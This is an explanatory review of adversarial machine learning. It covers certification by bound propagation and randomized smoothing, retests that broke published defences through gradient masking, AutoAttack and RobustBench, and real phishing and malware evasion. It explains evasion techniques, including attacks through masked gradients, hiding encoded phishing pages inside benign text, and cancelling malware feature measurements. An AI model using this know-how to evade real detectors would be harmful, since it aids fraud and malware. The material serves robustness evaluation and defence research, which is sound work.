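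The 2026 ranking had thirteen verifiers. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

Verification works best on small networks. One set of problems uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of these problems originally took days to solve. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. Because these networks have so few inputs, a proof can cover a whole region of flight conditions, not just the area around one example.

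Image classifiers are much harder to verify. The two vision transformers in the competition each have fewer than 80,000 parameters and only about 60% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. α,β-CROWN proved robustness to perturbations of up to 1/255 in 123 of 200 cases, after the proposers had removed the easy ones. By comparison, the ImageNet transformer that Wang and colleagues trained adversarially has a billion parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for a network with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allowed changes to every pixel and others to as few as one.

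A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and α,β-CROWN gave one, though these counts include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. The organisers can't catch every false proof. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a claimed proof stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer cases. These may all be correct, but the people who proposed the cases had removed those where a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably not have been penalised.

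Rounding also causes problems, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic but computers round at every step. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another, so they published two rankings, one of which also accepted counterexamples that worked only within a small tolerance. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn a claimed proof only if it worked with no tolerance on a fixed reference setup. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this rule makes the results reproducible but does not settle what counts as valid right at the boundary.

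### Randomized smoothing

Bound propagation has to follow the calculation through every layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's answers. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much it guarantees. The team was at Carnegie Mellon University, and Kolter also worked at Bosch's AI centre. Their method turns any classifier into a new, smoothed one:

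1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy copy and record its answer.
3. Repeat many times with fresh noise, then return the class with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against, so the developer usually trains the classifier on noisy images first.

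Suppose that the classifier answers "cat" on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. An attacker who shifts the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ as well. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of "cat" votes can't fall far. To find out how far, Cohen and colleagues looked for the worst classifier that fits the observed p. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, so that the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards the wrong side. For this classifier, the share of "cat" votes after the shift is

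Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the l2 size of the shift, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function. "Cat" keeps its majority while this share stays above one half, so the certified radius is

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64. A shift of 0.4 could lower the vote from 90% to about 68% at worst, and only a shift of 0.64 or more could bring it down to a tie. The proof holds for a network of any size or design. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond R.

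*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains this a second way. Smoothing limits the change in Φ⁻¹(p) to at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance the input moves. In the example, Φ⁻¹(p) starts at 1.28 and can fall by at most 2 per unit, so it can't reach zero, the point where the vote ties, before the input has moved 0.64. Lipschitz networks have a similar limit built into their design, so a developer can compute a certificate directly from the gap between the top two scores, without a vote.

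An l2 radius of 0.64 on a CIFAR-10 image guarantees robustness to l-infinity perturbations of only about 2.9/255. This is because changing all 3,072 values by the same amount gives a perturbation whose l2 size is √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. Covering the usual 8/255 requires an l2 radius of 1.74. With σ at 0.5, about 99.97% of the noisy copies would have to receive the same label.

### What the votes cost

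Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to pick the leading class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, p might be slightly below 1. The lower limit is the value at which a unanimous vote would have only a 0.1% chance:

p^100,000 = 0.001, so p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

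Φ⁻¹ of this number is about 3.8, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. Raising the cap to 5σ would take about 24 million samples per image.

More noise also raises the cap, but it makes the images harder to recognise. With noise of σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. With σ = 1.0, they certified 12% at a radius of 3.0, and clean accuracy fell to 44%.

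Each certificate took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with one graphics card. Predicting without certifying is much faster because it needs fewer votes. With 100 noisy copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a perturbation just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the system then often declines to answer. This may be enough to harm a service that has to respond to every request.

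### Microsoft and Google use ready-made classifiers

Training a special classifier for noisy images is inconvenient for a company that already has a good ordinary one. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), by Salman and colleagues at Microsoft, avoids retraining the existing classifier by placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The vote then works as before. The team could also apply the method to online image-recognition services whose parameters they didn't have, and they believed they were the first to defend such services provably.

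Denoised smoothing had lower certified accuracy than Cohen and colleagues' specially trained classifier. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, it certified 33% of images, compared with 49% for their classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25, it certified 56%, compared with 61%.

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Three of the six authors were at Google. Developers train diffusion models to remove Gaussian noise from images, which is what the method requires. Image generators apply many denoising steps, but a single step worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that extra steps add new noise and invented detail, which can only destroy information about the original image.

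With this change, certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5 rose from the previous best of 57% to 71.1%, with 82.8% clean accuracy. Much of the gain probably came from better components, since the classifier alone scores 88.6% on ordinary images and the system drew on training data that the earlier methods didn't have. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At 3.0, the system's certified accuracy was 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model.

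The table compares Carlini and colleagues' results with those for Kaulen's networks. The third column shows the largest l-infinity change that each certificate is guaranteed to cover. TinyImageNet has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes.

| Test set | Certified budget | In l-infinity terms | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 2/255 | 2/255 | 66.04% | 83.54% | bound propagation |
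| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity 8/255 | 8/255 | 35.49% | 57.19% | bound propagation |
| TinyImageNet | l-infinity 1/255 | 1/255 | 28.35% | 41.89% | bound propagation |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 65.5% | 91.2% | smoothing |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 35.5% | 81.5% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | l2 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 71.1% | 82.8% | smoothing |
| ImageNet | l2 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 54.3% | 77.1% | smoothing |
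| ImageNet | l2 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 13.1% | 60.0% | smoothing |

Smoothing does well on CIFAR-10 at small l-infinity budgets, even though its guarantee is in l2. At a slightly larger budget, it certifies almost the same share of images as Kaulen's network, and its clean accuracy is nearly eight points higher. At 8/255, bound propagation does much better. The 71.1% certified on ImageNet covers changes of only a third of one brightness step if the attacker alters every value, although it also covers larger changes to a few values.

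The smoothing figures date from 2022, and later work has improved on them. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a new best result for the diffusion version, achieved by training on cases where denoised images differ most harmfully from the classifier's original training images. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks are now the leading methods for l2 budgets.

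### Estimates that resemble certificates

IBM researchers and their university partners also developed CLEVER, a robustness score that resembles a certified radius but isn't one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) calculates it as the gap between the predicted class's score and another class's score, divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can change nearby. If the gap is 2 and can shrink by at most 5 per unit of distance, no perturbation smaller than 0.4 can close it.

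That would be a proof if anyone knew the steepest rate. CLEVER estimates it by computing gradients at random points around the image, taking the largest in each batch, and fitting an extreme value distribution to those maxima. Random points can easily miss a small steep region, and then the score is too high. A defence that hides useful gradients can inflate it too. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, adapted the score to some defences of this kind, and they call the result "estimated robustness". CLEVER's advantage was scale, and they applied it to a 121-layer ImageNet network when bound propagation could barely certify shrunken images.

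*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the voting in randomized smoothing with a formula and reports certification nearly ten times as fast. It also reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l1 radius of 3.0 (l1 adds up the sizes of all the changes), compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. But the formula treats the network as linear around each image, so the result is an estimate unless something bounds the error of that approximation. The 47-point gain is a reason to check for such a bound.

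### What a certificate leaves open

A certified accuracy of 71% on test images suggests that a similar share of new images would qualify for a certificate, but each new image needs its own proof. New images in a deployed system also have no labels to check answers against, so a certificate guarantees only that changes smaller than R won't alter the model's answer, which may still be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image by less than R, the certificate around the altered image also covers the original, so both get the same answer, but there is no such guarantee for larger changes.

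Smoothing adds a small chance of error, so at 99.9% confidence, up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents large Lipschitz networks, argues that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. It also argues that reducing the risk takes many more samples, but when the votes are unanimous, doubling the samples from 100,000 to 200,000 cuts the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius. Computing time is a better objection. Carlini and colleagues could process 825 CIFAR-10 images a second, so the 100,000 copies for one certificate take about two minutes, and certifying the whole test set would occupy one graphics card for two weeks.

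Defenders of certificates reply that no later attack within the perturbation budget can overturn a correct one. Cohen and colleagues call this a way out of a "cat-and-mouse game", since stronger attacks had broken many defences that came without proofs. The defenders are right as long as the verifier has no bugs and rounding doesn't matter. Their argument is a good reason to insist on a proof for a small aircraft controller with a few inputs.

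For image classifiers at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, certification sacrifices too much robustness. Only 1.34% of the checks on Kaulen's best network timed out, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, and better verifiers could hardly raise its certified score. Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained model, which used far more training data and has no proof of robustness, reaches 73.71% under AutoAttack. The certified network would be the safer choice only if a new attack halved that figure.

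## Why have so many published defences failed when tested again?

New attacks have more than halved the claimed robustness of many published defences, though not that of Madry and colleagues' adversarial training. Nearly all of these defences came without a proof of robustness, and their developers concluded that the models were robust because most of the attacks they tried had failed. Researchers who retested the defences found that those attacks had usually failed because they didn't suit the model.

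### Hiding the gradient

A gradient attack uses the model's gradient to decide which way to change each input value. Some defences destroy that information without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attack then fails to find the examples, so robust accuracy looks high.

Defensive distillation was an early case. Papernot and McDaniel, both of Pennsylvania State University, had helped to invent the method. In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), they reported that it stopped two existing attacks, including the one-step gradient attack. Most classifiers end with softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. In defensive distillation, the developer trains a network with all scores divided by a number T, such as 100, before softmax. That network's probabilities then serve as the labels for training a second network, also with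 scores divided by T. The developer drops the division when the second network goes into use, so its scores are about T times larger than an ordinary network's.

Suppose an ordinary network scores "cat" 5 points above "dog", with no other classes. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 99.3%, and a small change to the image still changes that probability slightly, so the attacker gets a gradient. If the scores are 100 times larger, the lead is 500 and the probability of "dog" is about 10^−217. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero, so the gradient of the loss also becomes zero. But the network still classifies every image the same way, because multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which one is higher.

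In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016), of the University of California, Berkeley, modified an existing attack by restoring the division by T when computing the gradient and making two smaller changes. On MNIST digits, the original attack had succeeded 0.45% of the time against a distilled network. The modified attack succeeded 96.4% of the time, changing 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. These results give no sign that distillation helps, but they don't prove that it makes a network weaker, because Carlini and Wagner had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The three attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which they published a month later, succeeded every time.

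### Approximating and averaging

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined how common the problem was among papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye was at MIT and the other two were still at Berkeley. Seven of the nine defences relied on masked gradients, and the team defeated six of those completely and one partly. (One of the six was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which its developers had not meant as a defence.) The two that held up were Madry and colleagues' adversarial training and a close relative of it. Because the team tested the whole set instead of picking easy targets, the results are good evidence about the defences of that year.

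The evaluators needed only a few techniques. One handles operations that have no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Because the rounded image looks much like the original, the evaluator can compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged, while still running the real defence to get the classifier's answer. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but this matters little over the attack's many small steps. For other operations, the evaluator computes the gradient from a smooth function that behaves in roughly the same way.

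Thermometer encoding failed when tested with this technique. Goodfellow helped develop it to break up the linear behaviour that he had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it appeared to reach 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each abrupt switch from zero to one with a ramp when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to improve it much.

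The original paper's own results showed that its white-box attack was faulty. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. An attacker who knows everything about a model can't do worse than one who knows less. Athalye and colleagues list similar signs. Something is wrong if a one-step attack works better than one with many steps, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or if an attack allowed to change the image without limit sometimes fails. With no limit, the attacker could replace the whole image with one from another class.

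Defences that use randomness need a different kind of attack. One ICLR defence resized and padded every image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random size may be useless for the next, so the evaluator computes it for many sizes and follows the average. The developers had dismissed an attack over so many random choices as "computationally impossible", and had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack. The averaged attack reduced accuracy to zero.

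### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

All of these are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. By 2020 nearly every new defence paper included an adaptive attack of some kind. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues retested thirteen defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. They shared their results with the developers. Those behind twelve of the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and those behind the other did not reply.

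The team chose thirteen defences that each illustrated a different idea, and left out any that seemed likely to fail in the same way as one already chosen. All thirteen failed, but a sample chosen this way doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Still, the team made the selection before testing and published every result, so they didn't hide any defence that survived.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deliberately masks the gradient by keeping only the largest values in each layer and setting the rest to zero. The slightest change to the image alters which values are kept, so the loss changes in jumps, and the gradient at any point is accurate only up to the next jump. With adversarial training added, its developers claimed 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each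 image, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

Another defence failed without masking its gradients, because the attacks first used to test it had the wrong goal. It tried to detect adversarial images by adding noise and measuring how far the class scores moved, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of them. They had tested it mainly with standard attacks, which produce images that are either unusually close to the boundary between two classes or classified with unusual confidence, and both kinds stand out. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an unaltered image from another class, both with and without noise. The classifier got every such image wrong and the detector caught none of them.

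Many developers tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that papers like theirs were partly to blame, because these usually presented the final attack without explaining how it was developed. Developers probably also have little incentive to look for a strong attack, since finding one would leave them without a defence to publish.

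Company researchers had a smaller part in these studies than one might expect. Carlini co-wrote all of them and had moved to Google by the 2020 paper. His co-authors on that paper were all at universities, with Tramèr at Stanford, Brendel at Tübingen and Madry at MIT. Carlini's involvement in every study also suggests that few people were doing this work.

### AutoAttack

A month after the thirteen retests, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, offered something much cheaper. The two Tübingen researchers combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which anyone can run without choosing any settings. Each attack tries only the images that survived the ones before it:

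1. The first is projected gradient descent with automatic step sizes. It starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when the loss stops rising well, and resumes from the best image found so far.
2. The second uses the same search with a different loss, which divides the correct class's lead by the gap between the highest score and the lower-ranked ones. If the top three scores are 5, 0 and −3, the basic version of the ratio is 5/8. It is still 5/8 if all scores are 100 times larger, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient.
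3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than published for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 and more than 30 for eight. The table shows why four attacks are better than one. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 after an attack with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

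| Defence | No attack | Published robust accuracy | First attack | Second attack | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training | 92.80 | 58.6 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
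| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other on Madry and colleagues' network. On the second network, the first attack barely works because the network's scores are too large, as in distillation. FAB fails completely against k-Winners-Take-All, where random search is the most effective attack.

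### What RobustBench allows

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built the public leaderboard around AutoAttack. They came from Tübingen, Princeton and EPFL in Switzerland. Since some defences defeat standard attacks without making a model more robust, they exclude three kinds of model:

- models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs;
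- models with random components, which may answer differently each time they see the same image;
- models that run an optimisation loop before answering, such as a search for a cleaned-up version of the image, because computing gradients through the loop is very hard or expensive.

One of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined was so random that it misclassified even unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the defence misclassified it.

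Developers must also publish a paper and normally hand over the trained model, so that the maintainers can test it themselves. These rules exclude some sound defences along with bad ones. Randomised smoothing, for example, comes with a proof of robustness but can't enter because it is random. Croce and colleagues accept this bias and say that they will relax the rules once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded kinds of defence.

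They don't treat AutoAttack as final either. Anyone may submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lower accuracy. AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack, which uses random search, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result, since random search shouldn't beat an attack with a working gradient. That happened with k-Winners-Take-All. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of once lowered accuracy from the 18.50% in the table to 7.40%.

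### MeanSparse

MeanSparse, the add-on whose gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared under a further attack, had satisfied all of these rules. In *MeanSparse* (2024), Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Sharif University of Technology in Iran add it to a network that has already finished adversarial training. They first record the mean and spread of the network's internal values over the training images. When the network is in use, any value within a set threshold of its mean becomes exactly the mean, and values further away pass through unchanged. If the mean is 2.0 and the threshold is 0.3, then 1.8 and 2.2 both become 2.0, while 2.4 stays as it is. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the object, but an attacker can exploit them.

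Within that band the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues note that this would hinder training, which is one reason they add the operator afterwards. It also hinders an attacker. Values outside the band pass through, so the network as a whole still has gradients, and the rule against zero gradients doesn't exclude it. Amini and colleagues also tried several widths for the band and kept the one with the best robust accuracy among those that preserved clean accuracy. If masking weakens the attack they used to measure robust accuracy, this method will favour a width that masks gradients well.

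MeanSparse appeared to raise the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.71% to 75.28%. The later test on RobustBench lowered that to 73.10%, using AutoAttack's own two automatic gradient searches with a smooth approximation of the flat band. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it modified. The apparent gains of 1.6 and 1.0 points became losses of 0.6 and 2.1. The comparison is slightly uneven, because nobody needed to adapt an attack to the unmodified networks, but there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse helps.

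AutoAttack's automatic warning did not go off for either model, presumably because the operator weakened the gradient attacks only a little, so they still did better than random search.

### Can a fixed test replace an attacker who adapts?

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two teams may put very different amounts of effort into attacking two defences. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on attacks that volunteers submitted, and Croce and colleagues report that too few arrived to give a useful picture. A fixed test is the same for every model and needs no expert. It would have exposed most of the inflated claims from 2018 to 2020 before publication.

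The leaderboard offers some evidence of how much a fixed test misses. Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench in April 2026, later attacks had lowered the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack by more than half a percentage point for only four. These were the two MeanSparse models, k-Winners-Take-All, and a network with an added block based on differential equations. The last model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% on adversarial images made using the original, unmodified network. Of the four, AutoAttack's warning had flagged only this model and k-Winners-Take-All.

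That is a good record, but the leaderboard lists only outside attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't show how hard anyone tried to break the other 94 defences. The rules had also excluded the defences whose robustness the test was most likely to overestimate. Most of those that remain use adversarial training with more data or a better network, and AutoAttack seems dependable for these. But if a defence adds a new component to the network, its AutoAttack score should count as provisional until somebody has attacked that component directly.

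The other worry is overfitting, because developers who know the test can adjust a defence until it passes, whether or not they mean to. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces the hand-picked set of attacks with one that a program assembles. The program may find a better mixture, but it chooses from the same attacks, so a defence that needs a different kind of attack would still look robust. Poorly implemented attacks also make every model look more robust, so AttackBench (2025) compares implementations.

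*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) combines a review of nine sources with a testing tool that has more than 50 attacks. Talluri is the sole author, and the review needs checking against the originals. For example, it says that AutoAttack found robustness overstated by more than 10 points "in most cases", when the real figure was 13 of 49. The tool includes a quick screening score that ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. The score is therefore a fast substitute for AutoAttack, but the correlation is no evidence that it catches what AutoAttack misses. Talluri also reports that 92% of the models flagged for gradient masking had it, but this figure doesn't show how many masked models went unflagged.

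Several defences use a diffusion model to clean each image before classification. According to Talluri's review, Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier tests of these defences had computed the gradients incorrectly and tried too few random draws. With both errors fixed, the robustness collapsed. Athalye and colleagues had described both problems seven years earlier. Smoothing certificates that use diffusion models avoid these problems because they don't depend on an attack failing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the whole field as a persistent cycle of defences being published and then broken, and argues that no current defence combines scale, proof and practical robustness.

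Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own. AI agents that read a defence's code and write an attack for it may change that. Talluri cites 2025 tests by Carlini and colleagues in which one agent broke 75% of defences written as clean exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code. An agent with a stronger language model broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures are probably out of date. If agents become reliable at this, a leaderboard could test each new defence with an adaptive attack written for it, and the effort required would no longer be a reason to use only a fixed test.

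## How do real attackers evade machine-learning systems?

The researchers who broke those defences usually had the model's code and wanted to know whether any attack would work. Criminals want to make money, and in the few records outsiders have been able to study, they mostly use simple tricks that show no sign of computing gradients. Phishers, for example, blur a logo or misspell "password" on a fake login page. Much of this evidence comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). Four of its six authors worked at companies, including Meta and the antivirus maker Norton.

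### A month of phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues examined the logs of a commercial detector that runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page, including one that identifies the logo and another that detects input forms. The detector scores each page, blocks or allows those with clear scores, and sends the rest to a human analyst.

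In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two authors looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. They had inspected about 4,600 pages by then, so roughly one in 46 qualified. The detector was uncertain about the others because they looked unlike anything in its training data, for instance when a company had a new logo.

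The 100 pages used simple tricks. Of these pages, 25 altered the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, and 20 used cropping. Others left out the name (16) or the logo (13), stretched the logo (11) or put patterns in the background (8). The counts for all eleven tactics add up to 147 because some pages used more than one. Six pages, for example, had neither a name nor a logo. Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades.

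Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the phishers probably didn't compute gradients, but the way the researchers chose the pages makes this hard to judge. Only pages that left the detector uncertain could enter the sample. As Biggio and Roli pointed out, an attacker wants a confident wrong answer, and a page that got one would have gone straight to its victims without reaching an analyst. The researchers then picked the 100 pages by eye. A faint perturbation is hard to see in a screenshot, so they could easily have discarded a page that contained one.

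Some of the 100 pages may not be attacks on the detector. A blurry logo could be a deliberate attempt to defeat text recognition or just a bad copy. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, and that only the attacker could confirm it. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), a study of how users perceive such pages, reuses the collection and repeats the caveat.

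The better argument is that simple tricks were enough to confuse a commercial product, so a phisher had little reason to put effort into anything more elaborate. This is convincing up to a point, but a page that confuses the detector hasn't yet evaded it, because the analyst may still block it.

### The 2021 phishing contest

In a contest in August and September 2021, skilled people tried to evade phishing detectors that they could query freely. CUJO AI, the security company that built the detectors, describes the contest in *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021). Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to alter the HTML until each of seven detectors put the probability of phishing below 0.1, while keeping each page's appearance in a browser exactly the same. They earned one point for each detector evaded on each page, up to a maximum of 70, and ties went to the entrant who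 had used fewer queries. Four of the nine entrants scored 70.

| Place | Queries | First and last submission | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two people from Kaspersky) | 320 | day 31, day 42 | hid the encoded page among Bible verses |
| 2nd | 343 | day 31, day 41 | not published |
| 3rd (Ryan Reeves, alone) | 608 | day 5, day 12 | hid the encoded page in a copy of Adobe's home page |
| 4th | 9,982 | day 17, day 42 | probably automated |

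Both published methods relied on knowledge of web pages. Reeves tried the home pages of popular sites until he found one that all seven detectors accepted. He put the phishing page inside it as encoded text, along with a script that rebuilt the original in the browser. Kaspersky, a security company, considered training copies of the detectors and attacking those, but that would have taken too many queries. Its team instead submitted harmless pages to see what the detectors flagged, and guessed that an unnatural mix of characters triggered them. The team then put Bible verses between the pieces of encoded text, which made the mix natural enough to pass.

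Kaspersky's attack used the fewest queries of the four but seems to have taken much more time than Reeves's. Two people over 42 days is 84 person-days, seven times Reeves's 12 (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight times). The fourth team used 31 times as many queries as Kaspersky, but a program probably sent most of them, and the team may have had little to do.

Person-days are a rough guide because they count days since the contest opened, and nobody recorded hours worked. Kaspersky says it dropped the idea of copying the detectors after seeing that the leader had needed only 343 queries. But that score appeared on day 41, ten days after Kaspersky's first submission, and Apruzzese and colleagues doubt Kaspersky's account. The true ratio could be well below seven.

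The scoring rule also rewarded entrants for spending time to save queries. Once Reeves had a perfect score with 608 queries, anyone else could win only by using fewer. A criminal with Reeves's solution would have stopped on day 12 and started sending out pages. CUJO AI left queries out of the scoring the following year. Its *MLSEC 2022* (2022) reports 78,214 requests in the phishing track, and the winner was not the entrant who made the most. Making many queries doesn't guarantee success, since one entrant in 2021 made 110,222 and scored three points.

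The contest is better evidence about skilled attackers than about commercial detectors. All seven detectors were versions of one model, with limits on more and more of its inputs, so a trick that beat the hardest version was likely to beat the rest. Contestants also saw an exact probability after every query. An attacker trying to learn from the commercial detector in the phishing study would have to subscribe to the product, visit the phishing page and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. A large service may also detect and block repeated queries, as Facebook does in the first of its four layers of defence.

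### A contest entry that did use gradients

Kaspersky also entered the contest's malware track, where the task was to alter 50 malicious programs so that six detectors classified them as clean. Its team trained a neural network on Ember, a public dataset of measurements from clean and malicious programs, and this time used gradient steps to find measurements that looked harmless. It then added bytes or whole sections to the end of each file to produce those measurements.

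The altered files fooled Kaspersky's own models, including some of a completely different design, but five of the six contest detectors still caught them. The sixth was so poor that almost any change let a file get past it. The team suspected that the other five did not use the measurements the team had changed, or cut off the last sections of a file before examining it.

The team made more progress by studying how the detectors worked. It borrowed parts from a clean Windows program and found a way to cancel out suspicious measurements. Ember's software adds or subtracts the size of each file section in one slot of a list, and the section's name determines both the slot and the sign. An extra section with the right name lands in the same slot with the opposite sign and brings the total back to zero. These changes would have earned second place, but some of the altered programs no longer behaved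 properly in the contest's test system, so the team finished sixth.

Researchers call the real objects that an attacker must alter, such as working programs or web pages, the problem space. An attacker can set each pixel of an image almost freely, but a malware author has to find a working program that produces the desired numbers. The winners of the previous year's malware contest used a cruder approach. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, they placed each malicious program inside another program, and all their samples got past every detector. The detectors included the winner of the defence round, which stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted.

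### Does optimisation pay?

In July 2022 Joshua Saxe, chief AI scientist at the security company Sophos, wrote on Twitter that adversarial examples were not a first priority for his team. Konstantin Berlin, the head of Sophos AI, gave an economic reason in the discussion that followed, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. Cybercrime is a business, he argued, and the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable trace in common, not computing an adversarial example. Without that variety, Sophos could find the common trace and block every file the tool had made. Berlin bet that his company would stop most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. He also asked why Sophos should prioritise this threat when many attacks of more common kinds already got through.

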